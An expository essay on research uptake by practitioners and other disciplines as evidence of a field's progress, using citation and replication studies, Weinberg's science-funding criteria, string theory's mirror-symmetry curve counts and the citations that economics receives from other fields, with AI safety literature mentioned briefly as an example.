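# Uptake of research by practitioners and other fields as a sign of progress

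## What uptake is and why it might signal progress

Uptake is the use of a research field's results by people outside that field. Examples include a hospital changing a treatment because of a clinical trial and a biologist borrowing a method from statistics. Philosophers and scientists have long proposed uptake as a sign that a field is making progress, largely because the more familiar signs come from the field's own members, who write, review and cite its papers.

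A field can produce more papers and citations without getting closer to answering its central question. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. It found that the more papers a subject publishes in a year, the more its citations concentrate on papers that are already well known. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers drew 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The study also gave each paper a disruption score, which is high when later papers cite it without also citing the older papers it drew on. It estimated that 49% of papers count as disruptive in a field that publishes 1,000 a year, and 13% in one that publishes 100,000.

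Size may not be the cause. Fields tend to grow as they age, and although Chu and Evans found an effect of size beyond that of time, they could not rule out other explanations. Citation patterns also don't measure whether a field has solved its problems, since a field could solve its central problem through steady work that builds on a few old papers. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that more papers simply mean more progress.

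AI safety is a current example. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 AI safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers at the venues it covers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Much of this research concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when people cannot easily check the systems' work. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and describes the safety and ethics literatures as "densely insular", with 83.1% homophily (a measure of how much the links in a network connect similar members). The two communities do not even agree on what alignment means. An outsider cannot tell from the 38-fold rise in papers, or from citations within one community, whether AI systems are any closer to being aligned.

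### Who takes up research, and how far

The outsiders fall into two groups. Practitioners, such as engineers, doctors, city officials and companies, want results that help them do their work. Researchers in other disciplines may find results from outside their field useful for answering their own questions.

Adopters can use a result at three levels. At the lowest, they cite it in a patent, a policy document or a paper in another discipline. At the next, they use it as a tool, running the field's software or relying on its method in their own work. At the highest, they change their practice because of it, as when a hospital stops performing an operation or a manufacturer tests its chips differently. Each level requires more of the adopter than the one below. A citation takes a line of text, whereas a new practice can take money, retraining and some risk to the adopter's reputation, so the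 adopter has more reason to check that the result holds up, though it may not be able to.

Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, used a finer scale with six steps: researchers transmit their results to practitioners, who then understand them, cite them, try to adopt them, let them influence decisions, and finally apply them. In 1998 they surveyed social scientists at 55 Canadian universities and received 1,229 usable replies. Of the respondents, 361 (29%) had not reached the first step, 630 (about half) said that practitioners had cited their work, and 412 (about 33%) said that it had been applied. These figures probably overstate uptake, because the researchers rated their own influence and an answer of "sometimes" over the past five years was enough to pass a step.

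In the survey, users' receptiveness to research predicted each of the first five steps, and funding from outside the university predicted the first four. Whether researchers had focused their projects on users' needs predicted none of them. Landry and his colleagues did not measure whether the research was correct, so they could not say whether sound work advances further than unsound work. But their results suggest that a good deal of uptake depends on the adopter's circumstances.

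They also describe how decision-makers sometimes use research symbolically, to justify views they already hold. This should worry anyone who counts citations, because a list of references doesn't show which citations are symbolic and which are to research that changed somebody's mind.

### Why citations within a field are a weak sign

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, tested whether specialists cite good work more than bad, using 80 papers whose experiments other scientists had rerun. The papers came from three large replication projects: 41 from leading psychology journals, 18 from leading economics journals and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. The projects had picked papers by journal and date, regardless of whether a result looked doubtful. A paper counted as replicated if the new experiment produced a statistically significant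 effect in the same direction as the original. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy collected each paper's citations on Google Scholar up to the end of 2019.

Papers that failed to replicate had, on average, 153 more citations than papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. For comparison, the average paper in *Nature* or *Science* at the time received around 40 citations a year, and the average paper in the psychology journals received between three and six. The gap did not change significantly after news of a failed replication. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of later citations of the failed results acknowledged the failure.

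Ignorance does not fully explain this. Before the replications, experts bet on the outcomes in prediction markets and predicted them well. The papers they bet against were also cited more heavily. In later work, two methods of collecting human forecasts predicted replication results correctly 76% and 78% of the time, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). So specialists can partly tell which findings will replicate, but citation counts don't reflect what they know. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that reviewers relax their standards when a result is interesting, and that interesting results then attract citations, but they could not test this because they had no data on rejected papers.

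Citation counts are probably a poor guide to whether a paper is right, but heavy citation is not a sign that it is wrong. In psychology alone, the citation gap between findings that replicate and findings that don't is small and not significant. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, looked at 190 replication attempts, of which 80 succeeded, and found that citation counts did not predict success in either direction. Their data were about 13 times more probable if citations and replication were unrelated than if they were related. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers and estimated that a published failure to replicate was associated with a 14% fall in citations, so the literature does correct itself a little. Citations do favor reproducible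 work in systems biology, where *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports an average advantage of 3.4 citations for reproducible models published between 2013 and 2020.

Google Scholar also counts a psychology paper's citations by psychologists together with those by economists or lawyers. So the evidence against internal citation (citation by researchers in the same field) as a sign of progress applies to some extent to the lowest grade of uptake, in which an outsider merely mentions a result.

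### The argument for looking outward

The idea that use by outsiders can be evidence for a body of thought is at least four centuries old. In *The new Organon* (1620), Francis Bacon held that people should judge a philosophy by its fruits and call it frivolous if it bears none. He complained that nobody could name an experiment that eased human life and came from the theories of the Greeks. It mattered to him that the benefit came from the theory. He granted that the chemists of his day had produced some useful things, but he thought they had done so by accident and by trying variations, while their theory confused the experiments more than it helped.

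Bacon's chemists illustrate the difference between making progress on a central problem and producing useful by-products. A field may supply others with instruments, software, techniques and trained people for decades without getting closer to answering its own question. These by-products can justify the field's full cost. They support the uncontroversial claim that clever people working on hard problems produce useful things, but they don't show whether the field has made progress on its central problem.

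John von Neumann (1947), in *The Mathematician*, explained why a field might need contact with the outside. He thought that mathematical ideas begin in experience, even if the connection is long and obscure, but that mathematicians then develop them by almost entirely aesthetic standards. They look for elegance, problems that are easy to state but hard to attack, and surprising twists in proofs. He noted that theoretical physicists have to resolve the contradictions that experiments expose, while a mathematician who gets stuck is free to turn to something else. When a subject is far from its empirical source, little stops it from developing "along the line of least resistance" and breaking up into a mass of insignificant branches. Von Neumann called this degeneration, and the only cure he could see was to bring more or less directly empirical ideas back in.

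He allowed two exceptions. A subject that has moved away from experience can stay healthy if neighbouring subjects remain closer to experience, or if its leaders have exceptionally good taste. The first is a reason to care about use by other disciplines. The second is awkward for anyone who wants an outside check, because people in a declining field will usually believe that their leaders have good taste.

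The essay offers little evidence. Von Neumann said that examples of degeneration would be easy to give but gave none, saying they were too technical for the occasion. His argument is also about what a subject takes in from outside, while uptake measures how much others use its results. The two are connected only if the people who use a field's results bring back problems, complaints and data, and only some do. In 1963 the physicist Alvin Weinberg made a more direct case for uptake by proposing a field's value to neighbouring sciences as a criterion for funding it.

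Von Neumann's essay also contains two examples that complicate the use of uptake as a sign of progress. Differential geometry and group theory began as abstract subjects and later became very useful in physics, one after about a decade and the other after a century. An observer who checked too early would have dismissed a sound subject as unproductive. In the second example, David Hilbert hoped early in the twentieth century to prove that ordinary mathematics could never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's results made that programme essentially hopeless, in von Neumann's opinion. Most mathematicians kept using ordinary mathematics even after losing the main hope of justifying it, because its results were elegant and useful.

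### Uptake as evidence

A rule from probability theory makes it possible to say how much uptake should change an observer's mind. Call a result sound if it is true, or if it does what its discoverers say it does. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × P(uptake | sound) / P(uptake | unsound)

The prior odds are the odds that the result is sound before anyone looks at uptake, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. P(uptake | sound) is the probability that outsiders take up a result if it is sound, and P(uptake | unsound) is the probability that they take it up if it is not. The likelihood ratio is P(uptake | sound) divided by P(uptake | unsound). If the ratio is large, uptake is strong evidence that the result is sound. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, the ratio is near 1, and even widespread uptake is almost no evidence.

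In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate findings from 164 papers and succeeded for 49.3% of them. If we use replication as a rough stand-in for soundness, the prior odds that a social science result is sound are about 1 to 1. Suppose that outsiders adopt 30% of sound results and 10% of unsound ones. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so the posterior odds are 3 to 1 and an adopted result has a 75% chance of being sound. If they instead adopt 25% of unsound results, the ratio drops to 1.2 and the chance to about 55%, barely above the original 50%. Dougherty and Horne mention a rule of thumb that ratios between one third and 3 are uninformative, though they prefer to treat the strength of evidence as a matter of degree.

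Lack of uptake is weak evidence of failure where most good work goes unused, as it may well when more than a quarter of researchers never pass their results on. In the first case above, outsiders fail to adopt 70% of sound results and 90% of unsound ones, a ratio of about 0.78, so a lack of uptake lowers the chance that a result is sound only from 50% to 44%.

An observer who relies on uptake may thus credit a field with progress it has not made because outsiders adopted unsound work. The observer may also dismiss a field that is doing well because outsiders ignored its sound work, as physicists long did with group theory and differential geometry. Nobody has a general estimate of how often either happens, and other shortcuts for judging research have a discouraging record. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) compared how well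 findings held up on re-examination with other possible indicators of credibility. The median correlation was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

The likelihood ratio varies by field and kind of adopter, so estimating it requires the details of each case. Four questions identify the relevant details.

1. What did the adopters use? They may have relied on the field's answer to its central problem or on a by-product, and they may have rebuilt their practice around it or only cited it.
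2. Could they see failure? An engineer whose bridge cracks finds out. If a failure is slow, rare or hidden, adopters will keep unsound work about as long as sound work, and the two probabilities in the formula draw together.
3. Why did they adopt it? Fashion, regulation, cheapness and the wish to look responsible can all sell an unsound result as easily as a sound one. If ten companies copy an eleventh without testing anything themselves, the eleven adoptions carry roughly the evidence of one.
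4. Did the central problem move? The formula gives odds that a result is sound, and a perfectly sound result may be a by-product, so this question needs evidence of its own. A company that trains a chatbot on human ratings, the method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can soon see whether customers like the answers, but alignment also covers work that those customers cannot check.

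## High-energy physics judged by its use to other sciences

Alvin Weinberg (1963), in *Criteria for Scientific Choice*, proposed a way to rank whole fields of science for government funding, giving a lot of weight to how much a field helps neighbouring fields. Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American centre for nuclear research, and coined the term "big science", according to Roberto (2024), in *Alvin Martin Weinberg*. The US government's spending on research and development had grown from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. Weinberg expected money or good people to run short eventually, and thought that if scientists did not choose between fields, congressional committees and budget officials would.

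He scored high-energy physics, the study of the smallest particles of matter, poorly. Physicists then assembled most of their present theory of those particles within about a dozen years, so his verdict is a good test of what a field's use to other sciences can reveal about its progress.

### Why Weinberg wanted outside judges

Panels of specialists advised the US government on which research to support. Weinberg trusted them to judge whether a proposal was competent, since they knew the subject and the people. But on such panels, he wrote, "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". He thought a panel of oceanographers, for example, would always recommend more money, people and training for oceanography, because no other field seems as important to them.

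He had a similar worry about journals. They help scientists weed out nonsense, but he thought there were now too many papers for anyone to read carefully, and that the literature of a narrow field tends to become a closed universe, where referees check whether a paper follows the community's rules but nobody checks the rules themselves.

Weinberg's remedy was to add people from neighbouring fields to each panel, so that low-energy physicists would help to judge high-energy physics and experts in conventional energy would help to judge nuclear energy. He didn't address the neighbours' own biases, which arise because they often compete for the same money. He did mention an outsider who had gone too far, Mortimer Taube, who had called the use of computers for anything but numerical work fraudulent. Weinberg found Taube unconvincing on machine translation, which now works well.

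### The criteria

Weinberg separated internal criteria, which only specialists can apply, from external criteria, which he considered more important. There are two internal criteria: whether the field is ripe for exploitation, and whether its scientists are competent. The external criteria are:

- **Technological merit:** whether the research helps to reach a worthwhile technological goal. A country that wants breeder reactors, for example, has to measure how many neutrons each fissile isotope releases.
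- **Social merit:** whether it serves human welfare and values, such as health, food, defence or cooperation between countries.
- **Scientific merit:** whether it helps other sciences. Other things being equal, the field with the most scientific merit is the one that "contributes most heavily to and illuminates most brightly its neighboring scientific disciplines".

Weinberg defended his definition of scientific merit partly by appealing to the purpose of basic research. He argued that if the aim is to understand the universe, a field whose unsolved problems hold back other fields deserves more support than an isolated one. He noted that X-rays were important partly because they extended the known spectrum of radiation, but much more because they let scientists see things they could not see before.

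He also quoted von Neumann's warning about degeneration in mathematics, and claimed that empirical sciences become "baroque" when they move too far from their neighbours. He said there were any number of examples but gave none. This claim about isolation is stronger than the one about purpose. A field can do excellent work and still be a poor investment for anyone who wants to help chemists, but if isolation causes decay, a lack of outside use is also a sign that the field's own results may be getting worse.

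### How the five fields scored

Weinberg applied his criteria to five largely unrelated fields whose researchers all wanted public money. He gave only one letter grade, an A+, and described the rest in words.

| Field | Ripeness and competence | Bearing on other sciences | Technological and social merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | Highest grades | A+ | Very high social merit, probably high medical merit |
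| High-energy physics | Plenty to do, and the best people | Poor | Essentially nil, unless it became a vehicle for international cooperation |
| Nuclear energy | Very ripe, with good people | Wide, in its basic aspects | Very high |
| Behavioural sciences | Good people, but no clear way to attack the important problems | Strong links with one another | Relevant to every part of human life |
| Manned space flight | Competent people, but unknown risks to astronauts | Remote | Remote from human affairs, with a plausible military case for big rockets |

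He admitted that he was not impartial about nuclear energy, his own field. He thought that reactors that could use the earth's vast reserves of uranium and thorium were ten or fifteen years away, given a tenth of the effort going into manned space flight. Such reactors still supply very little of the world's electricity, and a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields would have had reason to question his estimate.

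High-energy physicists originally wanted to explain the nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Weinberg thought they had had only modest success, though they had discovered many unexpected particles along the way. He could name few of their discoveries that mattered much to anyone else. One exception was the discovery that the laws of nature are not always the same for left and right, which overthrew a principle called the conservation of parity. He also credited the field with some useful by-products, such as better ways of focusing particle beams and very fast electronics.

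He objected only because high-energy physics used so many resources, above all brilliant people who could have done more for other sciences elsewhere. He was happy for society to support small-scale science that was of no use to anyone outside it, just as it supports artists and musicians.

The main practical difficulty with Weinberg's test, as he saw, is that scientists often find a use for a result long after they discover it. When Edward Purcell and Felix Bloch discovered nuclear magnetic resonance, nobody could have guessed that chemists would use it to work out the structures of molecules. High-energy physicists predicted that their strange particles would eventually teach the rest of physics something too, and asked for time to prove it. Weinberg replied that choices are always hard, and that his criteria needed to apply only to big science. That answer is reasonable for someone dividing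 a budget, but it doesn't help an observer judge whether a field is making progress.

### Weisskopf's reply

Victor Weisskopf was director-general of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, so he had as much at stake as Weinberg did. In their *Two Open Letters* (1964), Weisskopf accepted the three external criteria and even the definition of scientific merit, but he objected to the claim that high-energy physics was remote from other sciences.

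He pointed out that protons and neutrons make up the nuclei of all atoms, and that physicists had just found that these particles have an internal structure. He did not see how the structure of all matter could be remote from science. He conceded that most of physics and chemistry on earth can treat the nucleus as a heavy charged point, but argued that nobody would say physicists should therefore have left it alone. Relativity was not very relevant to most research outside high-energy physics either, and he thought it would have justified even more effort than high-energy physics was then receiving.

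Weisskopf also noticed that Weinberg was inconsistent in counting the violation of parity among the few discoveries that bore strongly on the rest of science, since it had little practical importance in any other discipline. It mattered because it changed how physicists thought about symmetry in nature. By that standard, much of high-energy physics also qualified.

Weisskopf's most concrete example now looks wrong. Astronomers had recently seen violent events in the centres of galaxies, and he thought subnuclear particles probably played a role in releasing so much energy. Astronomers now attribute the energy to matter falling into giant black holes.

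Weinberg answered that high-energy physics, however exciting it might be, was remote in the way cosmology was. Few scientists, except possibly cosmologists, were waiting for its results to get on with their own work. He thought quantum mechanics was a fairer comparison than relativity, which had cost little to discover and did help to explain details of the light that atoms emit. In 1926 the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up all of physical science, and quantum mechanics then let researchers in many fields advance faster than they otherwise could have. He could not imagine high-energy physics doing the same, though he granted that he was judging quantum mechanics in hindsight.

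Weinberg and Weisskopf disagreed about what it means for a field to illuminate its neighbours. Weinberg required that the neighbours be able to do something they could not do before, while Weisskopf thought it enough to explain what the neighbours' objects are made of. Weisskopf's reading may be closer to why people value physics, but it gives up the check by people outside the field. Chemists can say whether they use a result, but the people best placed to say whether it is fundamental are the physicists who produced it.

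### What the test missed

In 1964 Murray Gell-Mann and George Zweig independently proposed that protons and neutrons consist of smaller particles, which Gell-Mann named quarks. In 1967 Steven Weinberg (a different Weinberg) published a theory that unites electromagnetism with the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. By 1973 theorists had a theory of the strong force, which acts between quarks and underlies the nuclear force. In 1974 experimenters found a particle made from a fourth kind of quark, which theorists had predicted. Physicists call the combination of these theories the Standard Model.

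Steven Weinberg remembered particle physics and cosmology in the early 1960s as "cacophonies of competing conjectures", in a passage that The New Atlantis (2018) quotes. He was hardly neutral, as one of the main architects of the Standard Model, but he was frank about its gaps. In *The Revolution That Didn't Happen* he noted that physicists have to adjust at least eighteen constants to make the model fit their experiments, and that it leaves out gravity. Even so, physicists had made a lot of progress on the central problem since the early 1960s.

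Other sciences have used high-energy physics much as Alvin Weinberg expected. Cosmologists use the Standard Model to work out what happened in the first moments of the universe. Chemists and materials scientists still treat the nucleus as a charged point for most purposes, because the energies in their experiments are far too low for quarks to matter. Outside cosmology, other fields have mainly taken equipment, such as the ring-shaped accelerators that biologists use as sources of X-rays. Weinberg's forecast of uptake was good, but anyone who read it as a forecast of progress in high-energy physics would have been badly wrong.

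The likelihood ratio explains how both can be true. Suppose that chemists would use 2% of the sound results in particle physics and 1% of the unsound ones. If they ignore a result, the odds that it is sound are multiplied by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. This is almost no evidence against the result, because chemists would ignore nearly all results, whether sound or not.

Weinberg's test was mostly about funding. He never suggested that the results of high-energy physics were wrong, and he gave the field top marks for the quality of its people. The success of the Standard Model does not refute his view that those people would have done more good elsewhere, because nobody knows what they would have discovered in biology or chemistry.

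High-energy physics is a counterexample to Weinberg's claim that isolated sciences become baroque. Weinberg borrowed the argument from von Neumann, who wanted mathematicians to stay in touch with experience, and used it to argue that empirical scientists should stay in touch with scientists in other fields. But high-energy physicists could use accelerators to find out when they were wrong. Outside use matters more as a check when a field can't easily test its own claims.

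Writers on science policy discussed Weinberg's criteria for many years. Gibbons (1970), in *The CERN 300 GeV accelerator*, used a proposed machine at CERN as a case study in applying them. Governments paid for the accelerator, and in 1983 physicists used it to discover the W and Z particles that the unified theory of the weak force required. Physics Today's *What criteria should be used to establish funding priorities* later presented the criteria again as a guide to setting priorities. It is less clear whether these or any similar criteria changed how money was distributed. A physicist interviewed by Europhysics News in 1973 said that the US had meant to favour research with visible benefits, but had cut solid-state physics, which has many practical uses, almost as much as high-energy physics.

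### String theory and the curves on the quintic

An observer can make the opposite mistake with string theory. Its basic objects are tiny vibrating strings instead of point particles, and its supporters hope it will describe all the forces of nature, including gravity. Rickles (2010), in *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory*, defended the theory but acknowledged that it made no new testable predictions. Mathematicians have nevertheless used it a great deal, beginning with a problem about counting curves.

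The quintic threefold is a three-dimensional space that consists of the solutions to an equation of degree five in five complex variables, such as

x₁⁵ + x₂⁵ + x₃⁵ + x₄⁵ + x₅⁵ = 0

where solutions that differ only by a common factor count as the same point. Mathematicians wanted to know how many rational curves of each degree lie on a typical quintic. A rational curve is one that a point can trace out as a single parameter varies, with each coordinate given by a polynomial. Curves of degree one are lines, curves of degree two are conics and curves of degree three are twisted cubics.

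*Adventures in algebraic geometry* (2024) sets as an exercise a rough count that suggests why the number of curves of a given degree on the quintic should be finite. A curve of degree d needs five polynomials with d + 1 coefficients each, or 5d + 5 numbers. Four of these are redundant, because rescaling all the coordinates or relabeling the points along the curve doesn't change the curve. That leaves 5d + 1 unknowns. The curve lies on the quintic only if a certain polynomial of degree 5d vanishes everywhere, which gives 5d + 1 equations. For twisted cubics there are 16 equations in 16 unknowns, so one expects a finite number of solutions, but finding that number is very hard. Cox (2020) recounts in *Introduction to Classical Mirror Symmetry* that mathematicians had known the number of lines, 2,875, since the nineteenth century, and that Sheldon Katz proved in 1986 that there are 609,250 conics.

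Physicists came to the problem through string theory, which requires ten dimensions. To explain why nobody sees six of them, physicists suppose that those six are curled up very small in a shape called a Calabi–Yau manifold. The quintic is one such shape (its three complex dimensions are six real ones). The shape determines how strongly certain particles interact. Some of these strengths are easy to calculate exactly, while others are hard because they include quantum corrections that depend on every rational curve in the shape. Physicists had conjectured that Calabi–Yau manifolds come in pairs that produce the same physics but with the easy and hard quantities exchanged, which they called mirror symmetry.

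Candelas, de la Ossa and colleagues (1991), in *A Pair of Calabi-Yau Manifolds as an Exactly Soluble Superconformal Theory*, used the conjecture to avoid the hard calculation. They did the easy one on the mirror of the quintic and translated the answer back:

K = 5 + 2,875q + 4,876,875q² + 8,564,575,000q³ + ...

Here K is the strength of the interaction and q depends on the size of the quintic. If n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of lines, conics and twisted cubics, then according to their formula

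K = 5 + n₁q + (8n₂ + n₁)q² + (27n₃ + n₁)q³ + ...

Matching the terms gives n₁ = 2,875 and n₂ = (4,876,875 − 2,875)/8 = 609,250, which are both correct. The next term gives n₃ = (8,564,575,000 − 2,875)/27 = 317,206,375, which nobody had known. The same method gives the number of curves of any degree.

A string can wrap around the same curve several times, which is why n₁ appears in every term of the formula. Candelas and colleagues guessed how much each extra wrapping contributes instead of calculating it. Their main evidence was that they got whole numbers for every degree up to ten, even though the curve count for degree k requires a division by k³. If the coefficients had been arbitrary whole numbers, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 5 × 10¹⁹. This is strong evidence of some hidden pattern in the numbers, but not strong evidence that they count curves. In *Mirror symmetry and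 rational curves on quintic threefolds*, a guide for mathematicians, Morrison wrote that the argument had "a rather numerological flavor".

### The dispute

Two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, meanwhile counted the twisted cubics using conventional methods and a computer program. They got 2,682,549,425, more than eight times the physicists' number. Both groups announced their results at a meeting in Berkeley in 1991, according to the physicist Brian Greene, whom Manin (2014) quotes in *Forgotten Motives*.

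In SMRI's *Oxford University mathematicians Xenia de la Ossa and Philip Candelas in conversation* (2024), Candelas and de la Ossa recalled that algebraic geometers trusted Ellingsrud and Strømme, whose method they understood in principle, while physicists trusted the method in the paper by Candelas and his colleagues. Then Ellingsrud and Strømme found an error in their code, and the corrected program gave 317,206,375, the physicists' number. An email went round with the message "Physics wins". Greene wrote that this took about a month, while Candelas remembered a year. Morrison's guide still has a trace of the argument, where "Not any more!!" follows a sentence about difficulties with n₃.

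An observer who deferred to the mathematicians during the dispute would have rejected a correct result from physics, because the outside check was itself wrong at the time. But both sides were trying to find the same number, so one of them had to be wrong, and it was possible to find out which.

Katz, in *Rational curves on Calabi-Yau manifolds*, compared predictions from mirror symmetry with independent counts on other spaces, including one that a mathematician had made about twenty years earlier, and the predictions matched the counts every time. Manin (2000) recalled in *Moduli, Motives, Mirrors* that when the physicists announced their formula, nobody had settled how to define the number of curves in every case. Mathematicians supplied a definition, and in 1996 Alexander Givental proved the original statement about the quintic. Macaulay2, a software system for algebraic geometers, now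 includes a function called *rational Curve* that computes such counts, and Katz and Morrison (2022), in *Enumerative Geometry of the Mirror Quintic*, counted curves of low degree on the quintic's mirror.

This is about as informative as uptake gets, because the adopters could test the claims by independent methods and eventually prove them. They also had little to gain at first by following a fashion. Candelas recalled that some mathematicians would talk to physicists only with the office door closed, because they feared word of it would hurt their chances of tenure.

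### What the mathematicians did not test

The number of twisted cubics on a quintic does not depend on whether the universe contains strings. Mathematicians did not need to believe in extra dimensions to prove the formula, and Morrison removed some of the physical arguments from his version, though he admitted that physicists might find it less convincing. The mathematicians' use of string theory is therefore strong evidence for its mathematics but much weaker evidence for its account of nature.

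Some physicists and philosophers think that string theory's mathematical results are still some evidence for its physics. Rickles adapted an argument that philosophers use for the existence of electrons, which holds that if a theory's predictions keep coming true, its success would be a miracle unless the theory were at least roughly right. In his version, string theorists started from physical principles and arrived at surprising mathematical facts that they had not built into the theory, so perhaps those principles are on the right track. Similarly, Candelas said in the SMRI interview that he didn't think a theory so rich could fail to apply to the physical world in some way.

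Rickles discusses a good counterexample from the physicist Lee Smolin. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in the ether, a substance that physicists then believed filled all space. Atoms are not knots and the ether does not exist, but the proposal led Kelvin's colleague Peter Guthrie Tait to begin classifying the possible knots, and his work grew into knot theory, a lasting branch of mathematics.

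Rickles replied that the mathematics did give people some reason to believe Kelvin, as long as they had no better theory and no strong evidence against him, and that knots have since turned up in other parts of physics. By that reasoning, though, mathematical success is weak support that a single good experiment can outweigh, and string theory has no such experiment in its favour. The curve counts show that part of the theory's mathematics is consistent, which any true theory needs, but many false theories can be consistent too. In the same interview Candelas agreed that string theorists "don't have a hard prediction" yet, though he expected them to find one. De la Ossa said that one could even discard string theory as physics and keep it as a source of ideas for mathematics.

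String theorists have also helped other physicists. At the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, experimenters smash atomic nuclei together to make a quark–gluon plasma, an extremely hot fluid in which quarks are no longer confined inside protons and neutrons. The quarks interact so strongly that ordinary methods of calculation fail. Theorists used methods from string theory to translate some of these calculations into easier ones about gravity in a space with an extra dimension.

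Here the adopters could compare their calculations with real measurements. But Rickles, though sympathetic to string theory, doubted that it deserved much of the credit. He mostly credited two more general ideas: conformal invariance, which means that a system behaves the same way at every scale, and the holographic principle, by which a theory on the boundary of a space can describe everything inside it. Since string theory implies both, he allowed that one could still claim some weak support for it. But the collider measures how a hot fluid flows, and a model could describe that fluid well even if string theory were wrong about gravity.

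## What patents and other disciplines cite

Alvin Weinberg judged how useful each science was to neighbouring fields mostly from his own experience. Researchers can now count citations from outside a field instead, because databases record which papers, patents and government reports cite which research. These counts measure only the lowest level of uptake, a mention by an outsider. They help in judging progress only if they provide information that citations within the field don't.

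### Who cites economics

After the financial crisis of 2008, critics accused academic economists of writing for one another and for the finance industry. Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2020), in *Inside Job or Deep Impact?*, tested this charge by counting citations to economics from other disciplines, which they call extramural citations. They trusted these more than economists' citations of one another, which may reflect strategy, career worries or fashion. All five researchers worked in economics departments or business schools, so they were defending their own field.

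The 2017 working paper behind the article explains how they counted. For economics and each of 16 other disciplines, they picked one or two leading journals, such as the *American Sociological Review* for sociology. They then listed the 50 journals that these leading journals cited most in each decade since 1970, and assigned each journal to at most one discipline. The share of sociology's citations that go to economics in a given year is

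s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + ...

Here s₁ is the share of the first sociology journal's citations that go to economics journals. Its weight, w₁, is larger the more often the leading journal cites it, so obscure journals have little effect on the result. The weights add up to 1. Suppose sociology had only two journals, one with a weight of 0.8 that gives economics 5% of its citations and one with a weight of 0.2 that gives it 10%. The weighted share would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%.

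The data run from 1970 to 2015. Economics gained ground in most of the disciplines, though it lost some in finance and accounting.

| Citing discipline | Share of its citations that go to economics, around 2015 | Change | What it cites most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Just under 30% | Down from over 40% in the 1970s | Finance papers in economics journals, then macroeconomics |
| Operations research | About 13% | Roughly doubled since the late 1990s | Microeconomics |
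| Public health | 2% | Up from almost nothing | Public finance, which includes health economics |
| Psychology | A little over 1% | More than doubled since the early 2000s | Microeconomics |
| Computer science | About 1% | Up from almost nothing before 1990 | Game theory and mechanism design |

Some disciplines cite outside work much more than others, so the fairest comparison is how often a single discipline cites each social science. By that measure, economics was the most-cited social science in 7 of the 16 disciplines and roughly tied for first in two more. Psychology was cited most in marketing and management, and in most of the medical and natural sciences the study covered.

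Empirical papers, which estimate something from real data, account for much of the rise. By 2015 they received nearly 70% of the citations to economics from other social sciences. In mathematical disciplines, about half of the citations to economics went to economic theory and another quarter to econometrics, the statistical methods that economists develop.

Joshua Angrist had argued that empirical economics became more credible in these decades because economists began to use randomized trials and natural experiments. If he is right, outsiders may have been responding to better work. But the share of economists' own citations that went to empirical papers also rose, from just under 30% in 1990 to 50% in 2015. The other social sciences seem to have followed later, so someone tracking only citations from outside economics would have noticed the change after economists did.

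The counts are also a poor guide to whether economists have made progress on their central problem, explaining how economies work. A computer scientist may use game theory to design an auction, and a statistician may borrow a method from econometrics, but these tools would work just as well if economists could not explain recessions. The counts include hostile citations too. Angrist and colleagues reply that a critic who bothers to answer a paper has still been influenced by it. That is fair, but such influence doesn't show that the paper is right.

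### Is economics insular?

*The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) describes economics as a hierarchical discipline that pays little attention to neighbouring fields. It compares the flagship journals of economics, political science and sociology. According to the World Economics Association's *Are economists superior to other social scientists?*, the economics journals cited their own field much more than the journals of the other two disciplines cited theirs, and their citations to other fields went mostly to finance.

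Aistleitner, Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Citation Patterns in Economics and Beyond*, measured how much the top five journals of a discipline cite one another and themselves. In economics the figure was 27.5% of all citations, compared with 7.9% to 12.4% in psychology, sociology and political science.

Angrist and colleagues agree that economics was historically the least outward-looking social science. They found that it still cites the other social sciences less than sociology and political science do, but that since about 1990 it has cited them more than psychology has. The two sets of figures don't conflict, because a discipline can look open when judged by its top five journals if it spreads its citations over many journals, even if all of those journals are its own.

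An insular field can still have many readers outside it. Insularity does not prove that a field is decaying, though it would have worried von Neumann. Aistleitner and colleagues found almost the same concentration, 27.3%, in five specialized physics journals, and few people think physicists who study nuclei or semiconductors have lost touch with the physical world.

### From papers to patents

A citation in a patent looks like a harder test than a citation from another discipline, because a company pays for the patent and hopes to make money from it. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) describes how Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million scientific articles and measured how many citations separate a paper from the nearest patent.

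Suppose a patent for an antenna cites an engineering paper, which cites a physics paper, which cites a mathematics paper. The engineering paper has a distance of 1, the physics paper 2 and the mathematics paper 3. If another patent cites the mathematics paper directly, that paper's distance drops to 1, because only the shortest chain counts. The antenna patent also has a distance of 1, and a later patent that cites the antenna patent but no papers has a distance of 2.

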